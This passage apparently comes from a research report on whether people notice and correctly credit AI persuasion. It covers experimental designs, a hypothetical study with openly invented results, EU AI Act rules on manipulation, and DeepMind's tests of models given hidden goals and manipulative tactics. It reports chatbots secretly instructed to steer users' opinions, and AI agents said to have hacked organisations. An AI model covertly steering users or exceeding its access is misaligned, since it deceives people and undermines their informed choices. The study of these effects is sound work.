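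These results may not apply to persuasion. The tables named every feature that could matter, and the researchers had told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose. Participants also reported what they valued, not what had changed those values. Ruth could know that cost matters more to her than air quality without knowing that the chatbot had made cost more important to her.

Farber (2026), a student thesis, reports much worse self-knowledge. Among 471 people choosing between foods with nine features, only 12.9% ranked the feature that had most influenced their choices first. Picking a feature at random would be right about 11% of the time. But each person made only 27 choices, and simulations by Morris and colleagues suggested that they needed many more, such as the 100 they used, to measure one person's weights accurately. Some of Farber's participants may therefore have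 identified their main reason correctly but been counted as wrong.

People may also do better with help. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the choice-blindness experiment with photographs of faces, using 30 students. For one of each student's three swapped choices, the interviewer left the photograph face down and spent 17 to 45 minutes helping the student relive the choice. The interviewer asked what the student had looked at first, what happened next and how they knew they had decided, but never asked "why", because people tend to answer that by justifying themselves. Counting swaps they reported only later, students detected 80% with these interviews and 33% without them. The immediate detection rates were 32% and 10%, respectively.

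The guided interviews helped people catch swaps, but they may not have helped them understand their reasons for choosing. Spending half an hour recalling a face probably helps people remember it, which would be enough for them to notice the wrong photograph. Researchers could test whether memory explains the improvement by running an equally long interview about the face, with no questions about the choice. The interviewer also knew which photographs were false. In a persuasion study, the interviewer shouldn't know which version of the chatbot the participant used.

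### Changing one ingredient at a time

To test whether people correctly identify what changed their minds, researchers need to vary the possible reasons at random. Suppose a chatbot argues for net zero in four versions, with or without energy figures and in a neutral or friendly tone. Each person gets one version at random, and these are the average final ratings:

| | Neutral tone | Friendly tone |
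|---|---|---|
| No energy figures | 52 | 57 |
| Energy figures | 54 | 59 |

The figures add 2 points and the friendly tone adds 5. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of tone would be about 3 to 7 points.

After the final rating, researchers should first ask people to explain in their own words what moved them, because showing them a list of ingredients beforehand would suggest answers. They can then ask a counterfactual question about each ingredient, such as "Suppose the chatbot had made the same points in a neutral tone. What number would you have given?"

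People who got the friendly tone gave an average rating of 58. If they guess they would have given 57 with a neutral tone, they credit the tone with 1 point when it added 5. People who got the figures gave an average rating of 56.5. If they guess they would have given 50.5 without the figures, they credit the figures with 6 points when the figures added 2. People in this example know that the conversation influenced them, but they give most of the credit to the figures when the tone had the larger effect.

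Researchers should also describe the conversation to people who didn't take part and ask them to guess the same effects. If they also guess about 6 points for the figures and 1 for the tone, participants may only be reporting common beliefs about persuasion.

It helps to include a feature that probably has no effect. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to the extract's emotional impact, yet 86% of the students who had read the description said it had increased the impact. A study that tested only features that had an effect would miss this kind of error.

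Changing one feature of a conversation with AI can easily change others. A chatbot told to use more figures may also write longer messages, so researchers should check the logs for other differences between versions. They could have one model write the arguments and another change only the tone. The effect of one feature can also depend on another. If figures persuade people only when the tone is friendly, there is no single correct way to divide the effect between figures and tone, so researchers should compare people's reports with the average opinion change for all four combinations of the two.

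### What people said they had learned

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* describes two experiments with 14,779 people that used part of this design. Chatbots tried to persuade UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as child poverty and facial recognition. In the first experiment, the researchers instructed some chatbots to give information about the petition's issue, some to give information about the organisation behind it, and some to follow one of 200 other persuasion instructions chosen at random. They used five models with each type of instruction, which made 15 versions. The second experiment compared eight persuasion strategies.

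Participants rated how much they had learned on a scale from 0 to 100. The table compares the average rating for each version with that version's effect. The 95% confidence intervals come from a standard formula that uses only the correlation and the number of versions.

| | Learning and support for the petition | Learning and signing it |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment (15 versions) | 0.87 (0.65 to 0.96) | −0.15 (−0.61 to 0.39) |
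| Second experiment (8 versions) | 0.85 (0.36 to 0.97) | −0.16 (−0.78 to 0.61) |

When the researchers varied the information in the first experiment, information about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for the randomly chosen instructions. The versions that people said taught them more were also more persuasive, so information seems to have been one cause of the increase.

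This doesn't show that individuals knew their own reasons. Suppose that in one version, one participant rates her learning at 80 and moves 6 points, while another rates it at 60 and moves 14. In a second version, one participant rates his learning at 60 and doesn't move, while another rates it at 40 and moves 8. The first version has higher averages for both learning (70 against 50) and movement (10 points against 4), but within each version, the participant who reported learning more moved less. Participants also gave the learning ratings after the conversation, so some may have called it informative because it had persuaded them.

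The lack of a correlation between learning and signing is weak evidence, because 15 or 8 data points can't rule out a moderate relationship in either direction. The effects on signing in the second experiment also ranged only from 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points, which leaves less variation for learning to explain. In the first experiment, though, the confidence intervals for the correlations with support and signing don't overlap, so learning was more closely correlated with support than with signing.

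The second experiment compared strategies, which gives more direct evidence that information did little extra to get people to sign. Giving information about the issue was among the best ways to increase support but had the smallest effect on signing, about 16 points compared with 20 for the other strategies. The researchers also planned this analysis in advance, whereas the analysis of learning in the first experiment was exploratory.

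The article also found no significant correlation between a version's effect on support and its effect on signing (0.05 and 0.18). O'Keefe's much broader review, *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, found instead that the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour across 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a message. Until someone explains the difference, it's safer to measure both attitudes and behaviour and ask separately about the reasons for each. Ruth might support a petition because of the facts but sign it because the chatbot helped her plan when to do so.

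### Feeling an appeal and being moved by it

In the second experiment, participants also rated how strongly they had experienced seven psychological mechanisms, including emotion, making a plan to act and expecting to regret not acting. Each strategy generally scored highest on the mechanism it was designed to produce. A strategy that combined all the others scored high on almost every mechanism.

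People therefore seem able to report what a conversation made them feel. But the ratings can't show whether that feeling led them to sign, since someone who felt strong emotion may have signed for another reason. All eight strategies increased signing by fairly similar amounts, even though they felt different to participants. Much of the effect may have come from something the strategies shared, such as several minutes of attention to the cause.

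People are also poor at judging which message will persuade. In 2018, O'Keefe reviewed 151 comparisons between pairs of messages and found that the message people judged more persuasive was more effective in only 58% of them, which was not significantly better than chance. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* pooled 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes. That correlation could arise because people who like a message tend to agree with it, so it doesn't show that they can tell which of two messages works better.

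Asking Ruth how persuasive an argument was is therefore a bad substitute for varying the argument and measuring the effect. People's ratings of how much they learned were much better for ranking conversations by their effect on attitudes, perhaps because people find it easier to report an experience than to judge how much it influenced them. Another possible reason is that some of those conversations contained far more information than others, which made them easy to tell apart.

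### Watching a replay

People may give poor reasons partly because they have forgotten the details. In *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026), 19 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, using an assistant that suggested text for one side. Each person then watched a replay of their session, which showed their words, the cursor and every suggestion as it appeared. An interviewer paused the replay at particular moments to ask questions such as "What were you planning to write here?"

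The answers were more specific than a yes or no about influence. One writer had planned to focus on the positives but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another said a suggestion had made them think more about the disadvantages of social media and less about the advantages. A third denied any influence because they had rejected some of the suggestions, but the others could still have influenced them. Even a rejected suggestion can shape an essay, and two writers described arguing against points the assistant had raised.

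Some writers described the AI's influence in the interviews, so Bhat and colleagues' conclusion that writers didn't notice it is too strong for them. These writers may not have noticed the influence until they saw the replay, but the researchers can't tell because they didn't ask everyone about it both before and after the replay.

They also analysed 1,291 sessions from the earlier experiment by Jakesch and colleagues. People whose assistant criticised social media wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while those whose assistant favoured it wrote more about global connections. The assistants were assigned at random, so this is good evidence that they changed what people wrote about. The link between the suggestions a person saw and the topics in their essay is harder to interpret, because the assistant based its suggestions on what the person had already written.

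A replay reminds people of details they need to answer well, and lets researchers compare what someone planned to say with what they said next. It can't show what the person would have written without the suggestion. It may also create new errors. If Ruth sees in the replay that the chatbot mentioned insulation just before she changed her position, she may conclude that insulation convinced her, as anyone watching might.

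Researchers could test replays by asking participants what moved them, then showing a random half their replay and asking everyone again. If they also vary the chatbot's ingredients at random, they can check whether the replay brings people's reasons closer to the measured effects. They should also show some replays to outsiders. If outsiders identify the influential ingredients as accurately as participants do, the replay may provide useful evidence without improving participants' access to their own thinking.

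## Putting the measures together in one study

A single study can test each part of Ruth's claim that she thought it through herself by measuring whether her view changed, which ideas came from the AI, whether the AI was steering her, and what changed her mind. Nobody has run the study described here. Its design borrows from real experiments, but the results are invented to show how to score them.

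### The four groups

The study needs 4,000 people, and chance puts 1,000 of them in each group:

- a neutral chat, in which the chatbot discusses whether schools should start later in the morning and gives both sides equal space
- an undisclosed chat, in which the chatbot argues for the net zero policy without revealing that it has been told to
- a disclosed chat, which is the same except that a notice beforehand gives the chatbot's aim
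- an article by a professional campaign writer that makes the same case for net zero.

The neutral chat never mentions net zero, so it serves as the control conversation. Because it's about another disputed policy, researchers can also use it to measure how many people suspect an even-handed chatbot of taking sides, which they couldn't do with a chat about an uncontroversial topic.

The writer should get a list of the arguments and figures the chatbot used most in a pilot, and write about as many words as the chatbot does. Otherwise the chat might persuade people more just because it contains more material. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI beat championship debaters and professional canvassers. But after coaching, the experts could tie with an AI limited to human writing speed and message length.

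*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) also compared conversation with reading. Some of its 10,101 participants discussed a topic with a Google model that had a hidden goal, while others turned over information cards that favoured one side. Because the cards also made a case, the comparison measures only what the conversation added to one-sided reading. The invented study avoids this problem by including a neutral chat as well as an article.

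Even a well-matched article differs from the chat in that a person wrote it and it can't respond to the reader. If the two groups get different results, researchers won't know which difference mattered. A fifth group reading an AI-written article would help, but it would require another 1,000 participants.

In both persuasive chats, researchers also randomly assign the chatbot a friendly or neutral tone, so they can check whether people know how much the tone influenced them.

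### Three sessions, a week apart

1. **Day 1.** Everyone rates net zero from 0 to 100, along with nine other policies.
2. **Day 8.** Chance assigns the people who come back to the four groups. They all type a few reasons for their views on net zero and on school hours, then spend about ten minutes chatting or reading. After that, they answer these questions in order:
   - their rating of net zero now
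   - the counterfactual question, about what they would have said without the conversation or article
   - the rating they gave on day 1
   - what moved them, in their own words, and then what they would have said if the chatbot's tone had been different
   - which side the chatbot or article favoured, and whether they think someone had told it to.
3. **Day 15.** Everyone rates net zero again. They then say who first raised each of a list of arguments, some of which they have never seen. Finally, the researchers explain the whole study.

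Measuring opinions before the conversation as well as after it makes the results much more precise. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, cite a calculation of how many people a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20 standard deviations. It needs about 1,000 if it measures opinions only afterwards, but 200 to 600 if it also measures them beforehand.

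That calculation comes from *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias*, which found that asking beforehand caused little or no bias. In their own experiments with 13,163 Americans, Jordan and colleagues found that asking beforehand made effects look slightly smaller, but they still recommend it in most cases because the gain in precision usually matters more.

Some people will also drop out when a study adds a session, and *Balancing precision and retention in experimental design* warns that the expected precision assumes no one does. If 15% of people don't return after the first week, the researchers have to recruit about 4,700 to end up with 4,000. Waiting until day 8 to assign the groups at least prevents these early losses from making one group different from another.

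Participants in the undisclosed chat have to wait a week to learn what the chatbot was doing. Before they agree to take part, researchers should tell them that they may come across persuasive material, as Velez and colleagues did in their experiment. The final explanation could copy the one used by Akbulut and colleagues, which included a video, a written account and a compulsory quiz to check understanding.

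### Why the question about steering comes last

If the researchers first asked Ruth which side the chatbot was on, she might start to see the conversation as a sales pitch and mark 53 instead of 57. The question would then have changed the opinion it was supposed to help explain. Orchinik and Rand found that warnings given before a conversation reduce persuasion, and a pointed question afterwards might have a similar but weaker effect.

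It could also change how much influence she reports. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), people who had been warned that a chatbot was biased rated it 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive than people who hadn't. Some of that difference may be accurate, because the warning also made the chatbot less persuasive. A study of self-knowledge should avoid asking questions that create the same uncertainty.

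The source test is delayed until day 15 because a long list of the chatbot's arguments for net zero would reveal its slant. The counterfactual question comes before the recall question because someone who has just remembered giving a 45 is likely to give 45 again.

Some evidence suggests that hints matter less than researchers fear. *No evidence that post-experiment beliefs about deception cause participants to overreport suspicion* found that participants who were told they had been deceived before being asked whether they had suspected anything didn't report more suspicion than the others. This makes it less likely that the earlier questions will inflate the answers about steering. But the experiments measured suspicion, not whether opinions changed, so they don't show that asking about steering first is safe.

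The bigger risk may be that people keep their suspicions to themselves. *Assessing the adequacy of postexperimental inquiries in deception* (2012) found that participants are often unwilling to admit suspicion or awareness. Many researchers also don't ask about suspicion. An article by the Association for Psychological Science describes a review in which only 13% of studies that deceived people reported checking for it.

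### Invented results

Every group starts with an average rating of 50.

| | Neutral chat | Undisclosed chat | Disclosed chat | Article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final rating | 52 | 62 | 58 | 59 |
| Counterfactual guess | 52 | 58 | 53 | 54 |
| Experimental effect | – | 10 | 6 | 7 |
| Reported effect | 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Attribution gap | – | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Extra error in recalling the first rating (points) | – | 4 | 2 | 3 |
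| Said it favoured the policy discussed | 15% | 45% | 85% | 80% |
| Remembered who raised the persuader's arguments, day 15 | – | 30% | 32% | 45% |
| Experimental effect, day 15 | – | 6 | 3 | 4 |

The effects of 10 points for the undisclosed chat and 7 for the article are close to what Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 for a conversation with GPT-4.5 and a short message written by the same model.

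In the undisclosed group, people report only 4 of the 10 points, which leaves a gap of 6. With disclosure, the gap falls to 1, mostly because the chatbot persuaded people less. The actual effect fell by 4 points, from 10 to 6, while the reported effect rose by 1, from 4 to 5, so most of the drop in the gap doesn't show that the notice made people more aware of being influenced.

People report an effect of 4 or 5 points in all three persuaded groups, although the true effects range from 6 to 10. They may be giving an answer that sounds reasonable for a ten-minute discussion. Researchers could check this by looking at people who opposed net zero at the start, since opponents tend to move further. If the opponents moved 15 points and still report 4, their reports probably depend little on how far they moved.

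In the steering row, allowing for the 15% of false alarms in the neutral group leaves about 35% of the undisclosed group who noticed which side the chatbot was on. The disclosed group's 85% partly measures whether people remember the notice. The article group's 80% has no fair comparison, because nobody in the study read a balanced article.

### How precise the attribution gap is

Because the gap is the persuaded group's average guess minus the control group's average final rating, its standard error with 1,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 25 points for both is:

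√(25² ÷ 1,000 + 25² ÷ 1,000) = √1.25 ≈ 1.1

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so the undisclosed group's gap of 6 has an interval of about 3.8 to 8.2. This interval is entirely above zero, so that group clearly underestimated the chatbot's effect. The intervals for the disclosed chat (−1.2 to 3.2) and the article (−0.2 to 4.2) both include zero, so neither group clearly underestimated the effect.

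Showing that the undisclosed chat has a bigger gap than the article requires comparing the two gaps directly. Both gaps subtract the same control average, so it cancels out, and the difference between them is 58 − 54 = 4 points, with an interval of about 1.8 to 6.2. The interval excludes zero, so people were worse at recognising the effect of the undisclosed chat than that of the article.

Adjusting for the day 1 ratings would narrow these intervals. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), the control group's opinions before and after correlated at 0.94. With that correlation, the interval around the gap of 6 would shrink to about 5.3 to 6.7. A correlation of 0.8 is a safer assumption when the ratings are a week apart, and gives about 4.7 to 7.3. Both intervals assume that people's guesses follow their first ratings as closely as their real answers do.

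The study is less informative about what moved people. Suppose that across both persuasive chats, the friendly tone adds 3 points and people credit it with only 0.5. The interval for the 2.5-point difference runs from about 0.3 to 4.7, which just excludes zero but leaves the size of the difference very uncertain.

### If the article leaves the same gap

Now suppose people who read the article finish at 59, as before, but guess they would have said 58 without it. The experimental effect is still 7 points, the reported effect is 1, and the attribution gap is 6, the same as for the undisclosed chat.

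The undisclosed chat's result hasn't changed, but it is no longer evidence that AI is unusually good at changing minds unnoticed. A more natural explanation is that people underestimate the influence of any one-sided case, including one written by a person. Anyone still worried about the chatbot would need a different reason, such as its larger effect or the low cost of having it talk to millions of people.

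The estimated difference between the two gaps is zero, but the interval runs from about −2.2 to 2.2, so the undisclosed chat's gap could still be a couple of points larger than the article's.

Whether researchers compare points or proportions also matters. People in the undisclosed chat recognised 4 of 10 points, or 40% of the effect, while article readers recognised 1 of 7, or about 14%, so the article did worse proportionally. Researchers should choose the measure before they see the results, so that they can't pick whichever one supports the conclusion they prefer. Points are the safer choice when effects are small.

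### Why the scores shouldn't be averaged

Combining the results into a single awareness score would hide the most useful information. In the invented study, disclosure raises the share of people who know which side the chatbot was on from 45% to 85%, but memory for who raised which argument only rises from 30% to 32%. The average of the two scores rises from 37.5% to 58.5%, which a company could advertise as a big improvement in self-knowledge, even though people are almost as likely as before to mistake the chatbot's arguments for their own.

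A list of who said what might also improve people's memory for sources without helping them judge how much their views changed. Related measures of persuasion haven't always moved together either. Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of a model's manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs or behaviour, and *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* found a similar lack of connection between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour.

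Reporting every result separately increases the chance of a fluke. Five measures in three persuaded groups make 15 tests. If there were no real effects and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 54% chance that at least one was statistically significant at the 5% level. Researchers should name one main result in advance, such as the attribution gap for the undisclosed chat, and use a stricter standard for the rest.

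### What can go wrong

| Problem | How it shows in the data | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| No control group | There is only a change from before to after, with nothing to compare it with | Add a neutral chat |
| Nobody was persuaded | The experimental effect is close to zero, and so is the gap | Don't treat the small gap as evidence of awareness |
| People drop out unevenly | Groups finish at different rates, or the finishers had different first ratings | Follow up with those who left, and test how much they could change the result |
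| The wording gives hints | The neutral group says its chat changed its view of net zero | Try different wordings on random halves |

Without the neutral group, the undisclosed chat would seem to have moved people by 12 points instead of 10, and using the first rating as the benchmark would give a gap of 8 instead of 6. Orchinik and Rand say the before-and-after changes in their experiments aren't clean estimates of persuasion, although their comparison between people who did and didn't see a warning is sound.

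Dropout is a particular danger with disclosure, because the notice may annoy people who disagree with the chatbot. In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, 7.9% of people without a warning dropped out after being assigned to a group, compared with 11.6% of those told which way the chatbot would argue. That difference could be chance, but one of similar size could bias the results. If an extra 4% of the disclosure group left, and they would have given an average rating of 33, the average among those remaining would rise from 58 to 59, making the experimental effect look a point larger than it was.

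Even if completion rates are equal, the groups can end up different, because supporters might leave one group and opponents another. Velez and colleagues found that about 81% of each group answered the final survey, and that the people who answered were similar across groups.

### When hardly anyone is persuaded

Even a well-run version of this study would only provide evidence about people paid to discuss net zero. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the large effects found in studies like this haven't shown up in the real world. The experiment by Velez and colleagues gives the best evidence so far on why they might not have.

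They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters from three US states to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the person's view of universal basic income. It could do so at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

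After five weeks, only a third of the first group had seen basic income mentioned, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. That raised the figure to 60% by the end. The secret arguments moved opinions by just 0.034 standard deviations. Lack of exposure explains only part of this small effect, because the estimated effect on people who received the arguments was still only 0.068 standard deviations.

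Velez and colleagues also asked people to rate on a five-point scale how much they agreed that the chatbot "was trying to persuade me" and "felt biased".

| Increase compared with the control group, in standard deviations | Eight weeks of secret arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion moved towards the chatbot's side | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Felt it was trying to persuade them | 0.13 | 1.55 |
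| Felt it was biased | 0.12 | 1.28 |

They conclude that people noticed even the secret version. On average people did, but only slightly. Feeling persuaded rose by 0.13 points on the five-point scale, equivalent to 13 in every 100 people answering one step higher and the rest not changing their answers. The statements also didn't mention basic income, so we can't tell whether people knew what the chatbot was pushing. The figures for the open conversation probably overstate how perceptive people were, because the control group had just chatted about autumn and had little to be suspicious of.

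Such a small effect on opinion makes an attribution gap very hard to measure. On a scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, 0.034 standard deviations is 0.85 points. Even if nobody recognised any of that influence, the gap would be only 0.85 points, and with 1,000 people per group its 95% confidence interval would run from about −1.3 to 3.0. A study would need roughly 13,600 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the gap, or about 4,900 if it adjusted for first ratings that correlate at 0.8 with final ratings. A gap near zero in a smaller study wouldn't mean that people knew they had been influenced, because there would have been very little influence for them to miss.

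Questions about steering don't have this problem, because people can notice that a chatbot is pushing something even if they don't change their minds. In a realistic study, these questions may be the only awareness measure worth reporting, as long as participants have to name the topic and the side the chatbot pushed.

An earlier pilot on the same platform suggests a useful compromise. Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which secretly argued that it was good for mental health in one group and gave a balanced account in the other. The one-sided version moved opinions by about 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. On the 100-point scale, 0.17 would be about 4.2 points. If people noticed none of that change, around 560 in each group would be enough to detect the gap. If they noticed half, it would take around 2,200. This is still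 more realistic than a one-off survey because people are talking to an assistant they already use, and nobody has told them it favors one side.

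## What current rules and company tests ask about hidden influence

European Union law bans some kinds of hidden influence by AI, and the largest AI companies have their own rules and tests for manipulation. Several of these rules and tests mention whether people are aware of being influenced, but none requires a company to measure attributional accuracy, or even to ask people whether their views have changed.

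### The ban in the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's main law on AI. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) has banned AI systems that manipulate people in seriously harmful ways. The European Commission published guidelines on the ban that month, which list four conditions. A system breaks the law only if it meets all of them:

1. Somebody puts the AI system on the market, into service or to use.
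2. The system uses subliminal techniques "beyond a person's consciousness", or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
4. The resulting behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

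A plausible causal link must also connect the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists this as a fifth condition.

Ruth's conversation would almost certainly be legal. A chatbot that hides its instructions to argue for net zero might be using a deceptive technique, though that's debatable if everything it says is true. But the Commission explains significant harm as a serious effect on people's health or finances, and becoming more favourable to a climate policy doesn't qualify. The ban could apply if the same chatbot talked her into a fraudulent investment that cost her a lot of money.

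The third condition depends on what a person would have decided without the AI, which nobody can observe. The Commission handles this much as researchers do. Authorities normally ask whether a technique is likely to impair the decisions of an "average" member of the group it affects, and they don't have to prove that it changed a particular person's decision. They can also act before the effects have fully appeared. A randomised experiment would be good evidence of whether a technique is likely to impair decisions in this way.

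However, the Commission takes the "average person" in this test from consumer law, where it means somebody reasonably well informed and observant, not a statistical average. Courts there use their own judgement about how such a person would react. An experimental effect of 10 points would inform that judgement but wouldn't settle it. The Commission also allows authorities to look at specific individuals when a system tailors its manipulation so closely that an average isn't very informative. In those cases an experiment is less useful, and authorities would need other evidence, such as the conversation log.

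The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation. The Commission points out that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they get better ratings during training. But the ban doesn't apply if the manipulation is incidental and the provider has taken appropriate precautions.

### Where the law considers awareness

Awareness matters most for subliminal techniques. The Commission says these can influence people who remain unaware of the influence, how it works, or its effects on their decisions and opinions. These three kinds of unawareness are close to three of the questions about Ruth: whether the AI was steering her, what changed her view, and whether her view changed.

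Under that description, an argument that Ruth can read on her screen probably isn't subliminal, even if she misjudges its effect on her. A broad reading could cover a persuasive conversation whose effect she doesn't notice, but most of the Commission's examples are things people can't consciously perceive, such as images that flash by too quickly or speech masked by other sounds. The Commission also says that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly, because they carry the highest fines.

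The ban also covers manipulative and deceptive techniques that people know about but can't control or resist. A company therefore couldn't defend a seriously harmful system just by showing that its users had noticed the influence.

The guidelines come closest to attributional accuracy in their definition of an informed decision. The Commission says such a decision requires people to understand their options, the risks and benefits, and "the possible effects of the AI system on their behaviour". *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a proposal published while the law was still under negotiation, similarly defined an informed decision partly by whether the person understands the AI's influence.

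Understanding possible effects is still different from recognising actual ones. Ruth might know that chatbots can change people's minds and still think that this one hadn't changed hers. A general warning before the conversation could teach her that chatbots can do this without helping her recognise when one has. The definition also comes with no test for either kind of knowledge, and the European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the guidelines aren't binding.

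Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has required new chatbots to tell people that they are talking to an AI. That disclosure doesn't reveal what the AI is trying to achieve, and in the bookshop experiment many people reported no bias even when labels revealed the AI's goal.

The Act doesn't apply to AI systems developed and used only for scientific research, and the Commission specifically mentions research into how people respond to subliminal or deceptive stimuli. This exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so a laboratory study with a persuasive chatbot has stronger legal protection than one that adds hidden arguments to an assistant people use every day. Even the second study would break the manipulation ban only if it met the ban's other conditions, including significant harm.

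### Amendments and enforcement in 2026

According to the law firm Cooley, the EU's July 2026 amendments to the Act delayed many of the rules for high-risk systems but left the existing bans in force. The amendments also added two bans unrelated to persuasion, which took effect on 2 December. These cover AI systems that create child sexual abuse material and those that create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

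The amendments did change who enforces the manipulation ban. National authorities originally had this job, but the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, now has sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also made the underlying model. The AI Office would therefore investigate if an AI company's own chatbot manipulated Ruth, while a national authority would handle the case if a campaign group had built the chatbot on another company's model. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

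The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. McNeil (2026) reports in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* that, as enforcement began, the Commission named harmful manipulation among the risks these rules cover.

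*AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents hacked other organisations. This investigation is the first test of these powers, and it doesn't concern manipulation. Until regulators bring a manipulation case, it will be hard to know how much it matters to them whether people noticed the manipulation.

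### The EU code of practice

Companies that make the most advanced general-purpose models can follow a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, to help show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted for the Commission, requires companies that sign up to assess four risks for every such model. Three are weapons such as biological ones, cyberattacks, and humans losing control of a model. The fourth is harmful manipulation, which the code defines as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

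The definition emphasizes long conversations and cases where people "are unaware of or cannot reasonably detect such influence". This is the clearest reference to awareness in any of these rules, but it describes the risk without specifying a measurement. The code's standards require valid, reproducible evaluations, adequate time for evaluators (at least 20 working days is appropriate for most risks), and usually tests by independent outsiders as well. They don't specify what to measure for manipulation, so a company could measure how far its model moves people's opinions without asking whether they noticed.

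A company that wanted to test this part of the definition would need two measurements, because people can be unaware of an influence that they could detect if they looked for it. Researchers could warn a random half of participants beforehand that the chatbot might favour one side, then ask everyone afterwards which side it favoured. Suppose that, after allowing for false alarms, 80% of the warned group and 35% of the others correctly identified the favoured side. The steering would then be detectable, but most people would miss it in ordinary use. If only 20% of the warned group identified it, the steering would be hard to detect even for people looking for it.

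### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities. The company is concerned that someone could misuse a model to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm at large scale. Its threshold for this risk depends on the size and consequences of the influence, not on whether people recognise it.

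In March 2026, the company published the study by Akbulut and colleagues, which explains and extends the manipulation tests it had run on Gemini 3 Pro. The study consisted of nine experiments with 3,590 people in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. They dealt with public policy, investments or food supplements, and chance put about a third of the participants in each of three groups:

- a group that talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics
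- a group that talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive people or invent false information
- a group that read information cards favouring one side.

Everyone rated their opinion from 0 to 100 before and after. Among people who began on the opposite side from the model or cards, the researchers counted how many crossed the midpoint. Among everyone else, they counted how many ended with a stronger opinion. They then tested behaviour by asking people, for example, whether they would sign a petition or give up some of their bonus payment to support a cause.

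The model's advantage over the cards depended heavily on the subject. It was most effective on investments and less effective on public policy. On supplements, the model without manipulation instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the supplement cards may have been unusually persuasive because they looked like reviews from other people. Results also differed significantly between India and the UK or US in 22 of 24 follow-up comparisons.

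Another AI model checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses from the model instructed to manipulate and 8.8% of the other model's. Yet the two models didn't differ significantly in how often they changed people's policy opinions or behaviour.

Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change. People may have noticed these tactics and resisted them. But the researchers didn't assign individual tactics at random, so the model might also have used guilt with people who were already unconvinced. Asking people what they had noticed would have helped to separate these explanations.

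Akbulut and colleagues don't include awareness among the outcomes they describe in the main article. After the behaviour tests, participants rated their agreement with statements about the model's qualities, such as how helpful, knowledgeable and objective it was. The objectivity rating comes closest to measuring whether people detected steering, but it doesn't show which side they thought the model favoured. Both models had a hidden goal, so the study couldn't measure false alarms.

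Adding the counterfactual question would take participants less than a minute, because the study already recorded opinions from 0 to 100. The researchers would also need a neutral control group. Suppose people finish at 60 after talking to the model, at 56 after reading the cards and at 50 after a neutral conversation. If those who talked to the model guess that they would otherwise have said 56, they have missed 6 points of its influence. But their attribution gap would be zero if the researchers compared them only with the people who read the cards.

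The study's method of counting opinion changes would also hide the gap, because it counts an opponent who moves from 49 to 51 as having changed sides but not one who moves from 10 to 45. Researchers interested in awareness should analyse the original ratings instead.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules for their models

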